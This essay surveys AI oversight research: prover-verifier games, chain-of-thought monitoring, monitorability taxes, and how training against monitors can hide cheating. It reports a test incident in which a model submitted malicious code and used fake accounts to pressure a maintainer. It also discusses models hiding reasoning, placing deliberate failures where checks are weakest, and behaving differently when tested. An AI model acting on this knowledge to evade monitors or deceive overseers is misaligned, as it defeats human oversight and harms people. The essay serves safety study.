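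These guarantees hold whatever the AI does, which matters if its errors might be designed to get past the checker. However, someone has to break the claim into parts that a person can check, and the checks must have a known chance of exposing a false claim. Zhang and colleagues tested their approach only with language models in both roles, so they don't know how reliably people would carry out the checks. They also cite an experiment in which each judge saw one step of an argument. Judgements of single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the framing of true evidence can affect how people interpret it, so a correct verdict doesn't rule out manipulation.

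### How much accuracy is a better check worth?

Suppose a developer can offer an opaque model or a less accurate one whose work is easier to read. The rate of undetected errors is again (1 − accuracy) × (1 − catch rate). The figures here are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| Model | Accuracy | Catch rate | Undetected errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 98% | 20% | 1.6 |
| Readable | 95% | 80% | 1.0 |
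| Improved opaque | 99.5% | 20% | 0.4 |

The readable model leaves fewer errors uncaught than the first opaque model, even though it makes two and a half times as many. It would beat the improved opaque model only if the overseer caught more than 92 percent of its 5 errors, leaving fewer than 0.4 uncaught.

A fixed catch rate is unrealistic, since people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out in an argument about the effort of verifying accurate AI. But this helps the readable model very little, because the overseer catches only a fifth of the opaque model's errors to begin with. If the overseer caught none of the improved opaque model's errors, 0.5 per hundred would get through, and the overseer would still need to catch more than 90 percent of the readable model's errors to let fewer through.

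Checking also takes effort. Suppose that a correct answer scores 1 if the overseer accepts it, a wrong one scores −β, a rejected answer scores 0, and each check subtracts 0.05. The overseer checks the readable model's answers but accepts everything from the opaque one, because a check that finds so few errors is rarely worth making. Over 100 cases, the first opaque model scores 98 − 2β and the readable one scores 95 − β − 5, so the readable model scores higher only if β is more than 8. That threshold falls to 6 if someone can redo each of the four rejected answers correctly, with 0.5 subtracted for each. It rises to 9.9 if nobody can redo them and the overseer also rejects 2 percent of correct answers.

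The improved opaque model scores 99.5 − 0.5β without checks, which is higher than the readable model's score at any β. If the readable model's catch rate were 95 percent instead of 80, it would score higher once β passed 38. A wrong medical diagnosis could easily be 38 times as bad as a correct one is good, but a clumsy sentence in an email could not.

### Rare and deliberate failures

So far we have assumed that every error does the same damage. That is reasonable when no single decision can do much harm, because developers can watch the results, find the problem and retrain the model before the damage adds up. But an AI with access to important computer systems might do something that nobody can undo.

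Suppose the readable model and the improved opaque model each handle 10,000 cases, and each makes one severe error that does as much damage as 1,000 ordinary ones. If the overseer catches severe and ordinary errors at the same rate, the expected damage from undetected errors equals that of about 840 ordinary errors for the opaque model and 300 for the readable one. Accuracy hardly reflects this difference, because nearly all the damage comes from one case in 10,000.

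The readable model's advantage depends on the overseer catching that one case 80 percent of the time. If the failure is deliberate and the overseer never catches it, the damage is about 1,040 units for the opaque model and 1,100 for the readable one. The readable model does slightly worse because it is less accurate and its readability doesn't stop that failure.

An average catch rate can hide this weakness. Suppose an overseer catches 90 percent of errors on 9,900 tasks and 5 percent on the remaining 100. A random error has an 89 percent chance of being caught, but an error that the AI deliberately places among those 100 tasks has a 5 percent chance. Making the other 9,900 tasks easier to check would not raise that 5 percent. To protect against deliberate failure, developers have to improve the weakest checks or make it hard for a model to predict which checks it will face.

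In one incident, an AI tried to influence a checker directly. In July 2026, UK AISI asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The test had a real internet connection, and in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project. The project's maintainer had to decide whether the code was safe, and the model created fake accounts to pressure them into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

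It is hard to say how deliberate this was. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated too, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar behaviour in models from other companies. Someone reading the model's reasoning during the attack could have misjudged what it would say if asked.

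Severe failures can also be very hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of model activity for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. An automated filter selected 9.2 million records for Claude to review, and Claude found four serious incidents. A smaller search had missed one of them. No accuracy score would have revealed four incidents among that many records. The incidents weren't clearly deliberate, because the models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access.

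### If better models are also better behaved

Much of this would matter less if more capable models were also more likely to do what people intend. A model that never attempted harmful acts would not need a check, and even a good check stops only some of them. In the example with 10,000 cases, suppose the opaque model's severe failures were ten times rarer and the overseer caught them as often as ordinary errors. Its expected damage would fall from 840 to about 120, well below the readable model's 300. Even if the overseer never caught severe failures, the opaque model would do far less damage than the readable one. Giving up this improvement for readability would make people less safe.

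*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that more capable systems could make fewer errors than people do, and so need less oversight, and that they could help build better oversight tools. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in the Mythos 5 investigations. But Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

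If test awareness explains the improvement, it may not carry over to real use. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 and, in 43 percent of audit records, linked a sense of being tested to a real choice the model made. The figure for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of whether test awareness made the model behave better or worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses severe misalignment separately, lists underestimating test awareness among its limitations.

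Even without this problem, the improvement would be hard to confirm because severe failures are rare. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails severely in fewer than one in 100,000 cases, a developer needs about 300,000 test cases without a severe failure, and the model has to behave the same way in tests as in use. Accuracy on ordinary tasks can't replace this evidence, because a model can get better at its work without becoming less likely to do harm.

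A developer doesn't need to check every answer to gather such evidence, so it could still investigate a model that is opaque in much of its daily work. It is uncertain how long that will remain possible. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts in *Loss of Oversight* (2026) and concluded that current methods rely on features of today's models that are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them. Seven months later, in December 2026, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of those features were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

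## Training a model to give answers that a weaker checker can follow

Training a model to win people's approval can make its errors harder to catch. One remedy is to keep training the checker on the errors that fooled it. Researchers have developed this idea in *prover-verifier games*, in which a strong model (the prover) tries to convince a weaker one (the verifier). They hope that answers a weak model can check will also be easier for people to check.

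### The original game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a prover-verifier game in which the verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question that is too hard for it alone. The prover sends it a message. Training rewards the verifier for being right, but rewards the prover whenever the verifier says yes, even if the true answer is no. Both gain from a clear message when the true answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover gains only by deceiving the verifier, so the verifier has to learn which messages it can rely on.

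The aim is a verifier that is *complete* and *sound*. It is complete if some prover can get it to output yes every time the true answer is yes, and sound if no prover can get it to output yes when the true answer is no.

Anil and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on which player commits to a strategy first. A prover that commits first does best by sending messages that carry no information. The verifier's penalty is −log of the probability it gives to the true answer, and the prover's is −log of the probability the verifier gives to "yes". Suppose half the true answers are yes. If the prover's messages are informative, the verifier might give "yes" a probability of 0.9 when that is the true answer and 0.1 when it isn't, which makes the prover's average penalty about 1.2. If the messages carry no information, the verifier can do no better than give "yes" a probability of 0.5 every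 time, and the prover's penalty falls to 0.69.

A verifier that goes first can adopt a strict rule, such as accepting only what it can confirm itself. The prover's best response is then to send real evidence whenever it exists. If the verifier commits to its rule before seeing the question, the game is in equilibrium exactly when that rule is complete and sound. This type of equilibrium is called a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the first player has chosen the best strategy given how the second will respond. The proof assumes that a complete and sound rule exists and that the verifier can follow it.

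In one experiment, the verifier had to identify the colour of a plus sign in a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares, but could see only part of it. The prover learned to send the position of the plus when the plus had the target colour, and otherwise the position of the most similar patch, which the verifier rejected. The researchers then froze the verifier and searched for messages that would fool it. It still rejected nearly all false claims, whereas a verifier trained only with a cooperative prover accepted every one.

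### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models at OpenAI. The prover wrote full solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and the verifier scored how likely each solution was to be correct. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The researchers knew the right answer to every problem.

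The prover is one model with two sets of instructions. In its helpful role, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In its sneaky role, it should write wrong solutions that convince the verifier. Each round of training has two steps:

1. The researchers train a fresh copy of the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones. The examples come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, and half of them are wrong.
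2. They train a fresh copy of the prover against this verifier by reinforcement learning, using different problems and assigning it one of the two roles at random.

Only the verifier's training examples change between rounds. They now include the tricks that fooled the last verifier, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones.

For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions in one role, and its reward depends on how each solution's verifier score compares with the batch average:

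| Verifier's score | Correctness fits the role | Correctness does not fit the role |
|---|---|---|
| Above average by *d* | *d* | −*d* |
| Average or below | −1 | −1 |

A solution fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is wrong. In the theory behind the game, any solution that fits its role should earn more than any that doesn't. This reward breaks that rule, because the helpful prover receives −1 for a correct but unconvincing solution and only a penalty close to zero for a wrong one that scores just above average. Kirchner and colleagues used it because it worked better in practice. When they tried a reward closer to the theory, the two roles quickly developed different writing styles. They suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the style instead of finding the errors.

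OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky solutions changed between training rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In round 3, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. The round 3 arithmetic is correct, but the first step uses the wrong number from the question, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would miss the mistake.

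The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues separately trained new sneaky provers to attack it, and these generally needed more training to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack on verifiers from after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps.

When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced a weak prover whose solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were still hard to read. The researchers suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work at all, and that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They also say poor training settings might explain both failures.

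### What legibility cost

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose a lot, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. To test how well people could check solutions, they gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each one was correct. They excluded four contractors who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many mistakes on this prover's solutions as on less optimised ones.

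With checkability training, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they judged the original model's. But the prover's accuracy rose only about half as much as when the researchers trained it for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the final accuracy at 60 percent with checkability training and 80 percent without it.

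Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*, citing *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a 2022 post by Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors. Leike defines a performance tax as the performance a model loses when developers align it, or train it to behave as people intend. He suggests measuring the tax by the extra computing power needed to make up for the loss. If the aligned model always has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model, the tax is 100 percent. The tax can also be negative, because alignment training sometimes improves a model's scores.

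It isn't clear that easier checking justified the legibility tax here. Per hundred problems, the checkable model makes 40 errors and the other makes 20. If a hurried reader misses a fifth of the errors in the checkable solutions and two fifths in the others, eight errors get through either way. This comparison is rough, because OpenAI's figure combines wrong solutions that people accepted with correct ones that they rejected. The test also left out problems whose sampled solutions were all right or all wrong. But the comparison suggests that legibility would have to reduce accuracy less, or help readers more, to lower the number of undetected errors.

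There is even less evidence about deliberate errors, because the main experiment didn't show people the sneaky prover's solutions. In a pilot study, ten contractors had a minute to judge each of these solutions, and they caught fewer errors in those from later training rounds. They saw the solutions in order of training round over about a month, so practice or tiredness may have distorted the results. If the decline is real, this training makes a helpful model easier to check but also produces a sneaky one whose deliberate errors are harder for people to find.

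Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write answers that are easier to check. Their model had to solve the problem and present the solution clearly in the same text, and having to write clearly may have made the problem harder to solve. They suggest training one model to solve problems in whatever way works best, and another to turn its work into a readable solution.

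### Separating the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee built a system of this kind. They train a *solver* solely for correct answers, then freeze it. A *translator* reads the problem and the solver's solution, and rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's final answer. In its sneaky role, it is also given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a wrong one.

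The translator's objective is the average of two rewards:

½ × [*r*(score of the faithful version, whether it keeps the solver's answer) + *r*(score of the sneaky version, whether its answer is wrong)]

The verifier assigns the scores. The function *r* always assigns a higher value to a version that fits its role than to one that doesn't, and among versions that fit, it assigns higher values to those with higher scores. The verifier's objective is to tell correct solutions from wrong ones in both roles.

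Kim and Lee prove that this game is in a verifier-first equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts every correct translation and rejects every wrong solution. The solver doesn't always have to be right. However, the proof assumes that a perfect verifier is available, and a small model may not be capable of being one.

They tested the method on GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged collection of grade-school mathematics problems. The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the verifier had 1.5 billion. The researchers trained the solver and translator on 8,000 problems and the verifier on another 8,000. Accuracy on 1,024 test problems was as follows:

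| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Translation lost almost no accuracy, but this mostly shows that the translator can copy an answer. Its instructions include the solver's final answer and require it to finish with that answer, which it did 99.8 percent of the time.

Making the argument checkable is harder, and there is little evidence that the training achieves this. Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people. They report that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and that the faithful translations generally looked shorter and better structured as training went on.

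The 22.3 percent is also a poor guide to how much accuracy the split preserves. It comes from Kim and Lee's own version of the older game, which used different models and changed the training in several ways. The prover in that version had no space to work out the answer before writing its proof, which they say could be another main cause of its low accuracy.

One of their examples shows that shorter translations aren't always easier to check. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, so it lends 168 in total. Before training, the translator's version was wordy but included the final sum, 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it worked out the 42 and the 126, then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. Most readers could fill in that step, but the original model had left out the same step when it answered 126.

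The training reward may also encourage convincing arguments for wrong answers. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation that scores *d* standard deviations above its batch average gets a reward of −*d*, while one at or below the average gets −2. In a batch of four, a translation can score at most about 1.73 standard deviations above the average, so even the most convincing translation of a wrong answer gets a higher reward than one at or below the average.

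### Whether it matters how the model found the answer

Kim and Lee tell the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on whether the final answers match. A translation could therefore give a neat argument unrelated to how the solver reached its answer.

An argument that proves the answer does not need to show how the model reached it, just as a proof does not need to include the hunch behind it. Zhang and colleagues ask only for an argument that a person can test, because a model's account of its own reasoning can omit factors that biased its answer.

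It does matter when the argument only supports the answer. Suppose a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, and a translator justifies the decision by listing the applicant's debts. Every debt may be real and every sum correct, but the reader can't tell that the applicant would have got the loan at another address. To discover this, someone would have to change the postcode and rerun the model, or examine how it works.

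A complete argument can also omit something the reader needs to know. A translator might correctly prove that a program sorts a list but leave out that the program also copies the user's passwords. The proof would pass a check because it covers a narrower question than the one the user cares about. Checking that the program sorts the list and does nothing else would be much more useful, but also much harder.

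The solver's chain of thought would reveal more than the translation about whether a model cheated or is pursuing a hidden goal. The split helps a little because it doesn't train the solver to make its chain of thought look good. Kirchner and colleagues warn that such training could make a model more likely to hide its intentions.

A trained verifier offers weaker protection than an interactive proof, even for a claim that a reader can check completely. The guarantees of an interactive proof hold whatever the prover does. Kirchner and colleagues could show only that the attacks they tried became harder, and they say their set of attacks was far from complete.

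### Tasks without an answer key

Both of these training methods need problems with known answers. Without those answers, the researchers couldn't label wrong solutions for the verifier or reward the sneaky role for writing one. Checking only the final answer also means that a solution with a bad argument counts as correct if it ends with the right number.

Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on problems with known answers would also write legible solutions to other problems. They used only one dataset, so they couldn't test this. They suggest that without known answers, a verifier might have to rely on signals such as whether a model's answers agree with each other. But a model's answers can also agree because it makes the same mistake every time.

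A checker's approval isn't always good evidence that an answer is right. Zhang and colleagues had one language model, the checker, question another about its answers to difficult science problems and to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. For some pairs of models but not others, the answers that the checker accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. In two further tests, the researchers told the answering model to defend a wrong answer, and the checker rejected most of these defences.

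*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a model on mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to compare with a key. Experts graded a sample of model-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a verifier to describe the flaws in a proof and predict its grade. At first, the verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right grade for a bad proof, even if it had made up the flaws it described. The researchers fixed this by training another model to check whether the reported flaws were real.

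The researchers then trained a model to write proofs. About three quarters of its reward came from the verifier's grade, and the rest depended on how accurately the model assessed its own proof. As the proofs became harder to grade, the researchers ran many checks on each one and used the results to train the verifier further. They needed no expert grades in the last two rounds.

Using a lot of computing power on each problem, the final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition in which the best human scored 90. So training can reward the argument itself and still produce a very capable model.

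This approach relied on experts at the start, and on a subject in which they largely agree about what counts as a flaw. Such agreement would be much harder to get for a business plan or a political forecast. Each new proof writer also started as a copy of the verifier, so the verifier wasn't a weaker model, and its approval doesn't show that a less capable reader could follow the proof.

### When legibility and accuracy improve together

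Several recent methods suggest that training a model to check work can also make it better at solving problems. *RL Tango* (2025) trains a solver and a verifier together. The verifier is rewarded only for its verdicts on whole solutions, but it gradually learns to judge individual steps, which gives the solver more useful feedback. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for checking its own answers made it about as good at solving problems as ordinary training did, and improved its written reasoning.

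Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested something closer to legibility for a weaker reader. They cut off a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning at a random point, between 30 and 90 percent of the way through, and had a 3-billion-parameter model finish it. The larger model earned a reward if the smaller one reached the right answer, and this reward counted ten times as much as the reward for its own correct answer.

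| Mathematics test | Accuracy, correctness reward only | Accuracy, with the added reward |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| MATH-500 | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.8% | 53.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 11.6% | 14.8% |

Accuracy rose on all four tests, so in this experiment the legibility tax was slightly negative. On MATH-500, the model matched the accuracy of ordinary training in about 40% as many steps, although each step takes more computing power because the smaller model finishes the solution. The added reward probably helped because it gave the model feedback on its partial work as well as on its final answer.

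This method has no sneaky prover, so the task is easier than the one Kirchner and colleagues set. It also rewards reasoning that a small model can continue, which isn't quite the same as reasoning that someone can check. A model could earn the reward by stating the answer early, which would help the smaller model without showing that the answer is right.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used a similar idea to compare 12 publicly released reasoning models. They gave two small models longer and longer portions of each model's reasoning and measured how often the small models reached the right answer. Leaving out the portions that already contained the answer changed the rankings only slightly.

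More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to the small ones, with a correlation of −0.39. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate at 81 percent, but came eleventh out of twelve for usefulness. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1 were clear exceptions, tying for third in accuracy at 70 percent and coming first and third for usefulness. With so few models, the correlation might be quite different in another selection. The models also differed in size, design and training, so the comparison can't show that making a given model more legible would lower its accuracy. Roytburg and colleagues ask whether the tradeoff is unavoidable or exists only because developers haven't tried to train for both accuracy and legibility. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that developers can sometimes improve both, at least with small models and mathematics problems.

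Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether useful reasoning was easier to check, by asking weak models to decide whether a piece of reasoning was correct. In mathematics, the weak models caught a larger share of the errors and raised fewer false alarms when the reasoning came from models that had scored well for usefulness. On logic puzzles from law school admission tests, they raised fewer false alarms but didn't catch a larger share of the errors. On graduate-level science questions, usefulness made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for the length of the reasoning. They think this is because the weak models didn't know enough science.

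## What it costs to keep a model's written reasoning useful

Prover-verifier training changes the solutions a model shows its reader, but an overseer can also use the chain of thought behind them. A *monitor*, usually another AI model, can read the chain of thought and flag anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, have the model try again or send the case to a person. Keeping the chain of thought useful for monitoring may require extra computation, or giving up kinds of training that would improve the model.

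### Why hard tasks leave a written trail

Korbak and colleagues base their case for monitoring a model's written reasoning on its role as working memory. A transformer passes each token (a word or part of a word) through a fixed stack of layers. Later layers can use what earlier ones have worked out, but a result can return to the first layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back in. If a model could do ten dependent steps in one pass through the stack, it would have to write something at least every ten steps to solve a problem that takes a hundred.

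If a model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning, the text must contain information the model needs, but people may not be able to understand it. The model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think models don't do this by default, because they learned language from human writing and tend to use words as people do. Their argument therefore applies only if the task is too hard to do without writing and the model writes in ordinary language.

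Even then, the written reasoning may leave out what the monitor most needs to see. If an AI agent builds a payment system and plants a flaw in it, the agent needs long written reasoning to build the system, but the decision to plant the flaw might be simple enough to make without writing it down. The monitor would then read only sound engineering and find nothing wrong.

Korbak and colleagues think that many of the worst harms, such as an AI copying itself out of a company's computers without anyone noticing, would need long planning. They leave open whether all of the worst harms would. As people give AI systems more authority, a single bad command could do great damage, and an AI might choose that command without any written reasoning.

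Models often write out reasoning that they could have done without writing. A monitor that reads this text can still catch misbehavior, but finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence that the model is safe, because it could have planned the misbehavior without writing it down. The evidence is stronger when the misbehavior would have required written planning.

### How the text can mislead

A chain of thought can leave out something that influenced the answer, such as a hint in the question. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes this problem in the company's models and others.

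A model's written reasoning can also contain shorthand. A model that writes "same trick as before, so 14" may have used a valid step that a stronger reader could reconstruct but a weaker one couldn't. The shorthand isn't false, and it may be all the model needs to continue.

If a model can answer a question without writing out its reasoning, the text may be a justification composed after the network has in effect settled on an answer. The argument might still help someone check whether the answer is right, but it would be a poor guide to what the model will do in another case. Brodsky's *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026) reports that models in some experiments have also hidden reasoning that would have exposed them. However, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models were not yet good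 at controlling what they write.

### Scoring how readable and complete it is

Researchers need to measure these weaknesses before they can say what they would give up to avoid them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* has a language model score each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. A coverage score of 2, for example, means several important steps are missing.

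The method scores only correct answers to difficult problems. On easy problems, the written reasoning may only justify an answer the model had already reached, and on problems the model gets wrong, a confused chain of thought may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of openness. To test the scoring, the researchers damaged good chains of thought. Encoding the text or filling it with nonsense words cut the legibility score to at most half the maximum, and deleting important steps lowered the coverage score.

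The researchers then scored five reasoning models on hard science, mathematics and puzzle questions. Legibility ranged from 97.3 to 99.9 percent of the maximum, and coverage from 95.3 to 99.4 percent. The lapses included final answers that were missing from the reasoning. These scores describe how models write when they have no incentive to evade a monitor, and the researchers recommend separate tests for models that might try to evade one.

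A weak overseer may be unable to follow reasoning that a capable rater scores highly. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning scored 99.7 percent for legibility and 96.7 percent for coverage in one study, but Roytburg and colleagues found it among the least useful to small models. The gap may arise because the two studies used different questions, but a strong rater may also fill in skipped steps that a small model can't.

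The small models' ability to catch real mistakes also varied widely. Roytburg and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the checker finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. On mathematics problems that most of the reasoning models got wrong, a small checker scored 0.85 with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 0.47 with GPT-OSS-120B's. It scored 0.63 with the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller and less accurate model from the same family as GPT-OSS-120B.

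### Scoring whether a monitor can use it

Legibility and coverage measure the text, but a developer ultimately wants to know whether a monitor can tell good behavior from bad. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures this with *g-mean²*, which is the share of bad cases the monitor flags (the true positive rate) multiplied by the share of good cases it leaves alone (the true negative rate).

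Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs:

| Monitor | Cheating runs flagged | Honest runs left alone | Accuracy | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 90% | 0 |
| Flags everything | 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 10% | 0 |
| Flags half at random | 50 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Reads the reasoning | 80 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 89% | 0.72 |

The monitor that reads the reasoning is slightly less accurate than one that does nothing, but only the first is any use.

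A monitor with a good g-mean² can still raise many false alarms. If the model cheated in only one run per thousand, the last monitor would keep its score of 0.72, but fewer than one in a hundred of its flags would be correct. Korbak and colleagues point out that such a monitor can still be worth having where a false alarm does little harm, for example if the model can try again.

A low score may come from a problem with either the text or the monitor. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* shows that the chain of thought must carry some information about the output for monitoring to work, but that this is not enough. The monitor must also extract the information and judge it correctly.

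OpenAI built 13 tests spanning 24 task environments. Some change one thing, such as adding a hint to a question, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor must identify which one the model used. In the rest, the monitor must predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated.

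In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and answers, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. The clearest exception was a test of whether models changed their moral judgements to please the user, where monitorability was very low. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument, since such a judgement may need little written reasoning.

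### Thinking longer with a smaller model

A larger network does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of a task without writing anything down. OpenAI tested whether this makes larger models harder to monitor. It trained a series of models, using up to about a hundred times as much computing power in the initial training of some as in that of others. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and ran each one with different amounts of reasoning.

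Among models with similar scores on standard tests, smaller ones that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor than larger ones that reasoned briefly. A developer could therefore replace a large model with a smaller one and let it reason for longer. This takes more computation, and the large model would have been somewhat more capable if it had used that computation for longer reasoning. OpenAI calls this lost capability a *monitorability tax*, and describes the loss as small and the gain in monitorability as large.

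This example uses invented figures. Suppose the large model uses 10 units of computation per thousand tokens and answers in a thousand tokens, while the small model uses 1 unit per thousand tokens but needs 20,000 tokens to do as well. The small model then uses 20 units per answer instead of the large model's 10, which is a tax of 100 percent by Jan Leike's measure.

Suppose the large model could also use 20 units, and would then be right 84 percent of the time against the small model's 82. If the overseer catches half of the large model's errors, 8 per hundred cases get through. Fewer get through with the small model if the overseer catches more than 56 percent of its 18 errors. Two points of accuracy would be worth giving up for even a modest improvement in checking, as long as the extra computation is affordable and users can wait for the longer answers. OpenAI's comparison didn't take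 waiting time into account.

OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one departed noticeably from the pattern of the others, perhaps by chance. The capability tests also resembled the tasks the models had trained on, so the tax could be larger on unfamiliar work, where a small model may lack knowledge that extra reasoning can't supply.

### Leaving the reasoning out of the reward

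In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalized models during training when a monitor spotted cheating in their chain of thought. A little of this training made the models more capable and better behaved. With too much, they kept cheating, but the monitor could no longer detect it in their reasoning. The researchers concluded that developers may have to give up these gains to keep the monitor useful, and they called that sacrifice a monitorability tax too.

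The forgone benefit is hard to measure, because the monitor that would measure it may have stopped working. Suppose a model cheats on 10 of 100 tasks and the monitor catches 9. Training against the monitor cuts the cheating to 4 tasks, and one of two things happens to the catch rate:

| | Tasks with cheating | Catch rate | Flagged | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
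| After, monitor still works | 4 | 80% | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| After, monitor damaged | 4 | 25% | 1 | 3 |

These figures are also invented. If the monitor still works, the training was worthwhile, and a developer who refused to do it would have accepted six extra cases of cheating for no benefit. If the training damaged the monitor, undetected cheating has tripled. But the developer sees only the flags, and the damaged monitor raises the fewest, so the worst outcome looks like the best. To find out which has happened, the developer needs a test for cheating that doesn't depend on the reasoning.

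Korbak and colleagues would allow exceptions to the ban on rewarding reasoning. They think some training on the reasoning might make models much safer, or help people supervise work whose results are hard to judge. They say a developer could reasonably accept slightly worse monitoring in exchange for a large improvement in a model's behavior. They also warn that showing chains of thought to users might push companies to clean them up for legal or reputational reasons.

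Leaving a model's reasoning out of the reward doesn't fully protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training a model to give safe-looking answers can make its reasoning look safe as well. The habit may spread from the answers to the reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning that came before it. The paper presents two remedies that improved both monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training.

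The text may also become harder to read when training rewards only correct results. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models trained this way drifted away from readable English. The Chinese company DeepSeek had this problem with R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed languages in its chains of thought. When training its successor, R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, and reported in 2025 that this slightly lowered performance. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* found that the finished R1 still occasionally switched to Chinese but scored 99.2 percent for legibility. Here, rewarding the text directly seems to have made it much more readable with little loss of accuracy. Rewarding a model for using one language also creates much less incentive to hide anything than rewarding it for having no bad intentions.

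### What brevity saves and loses

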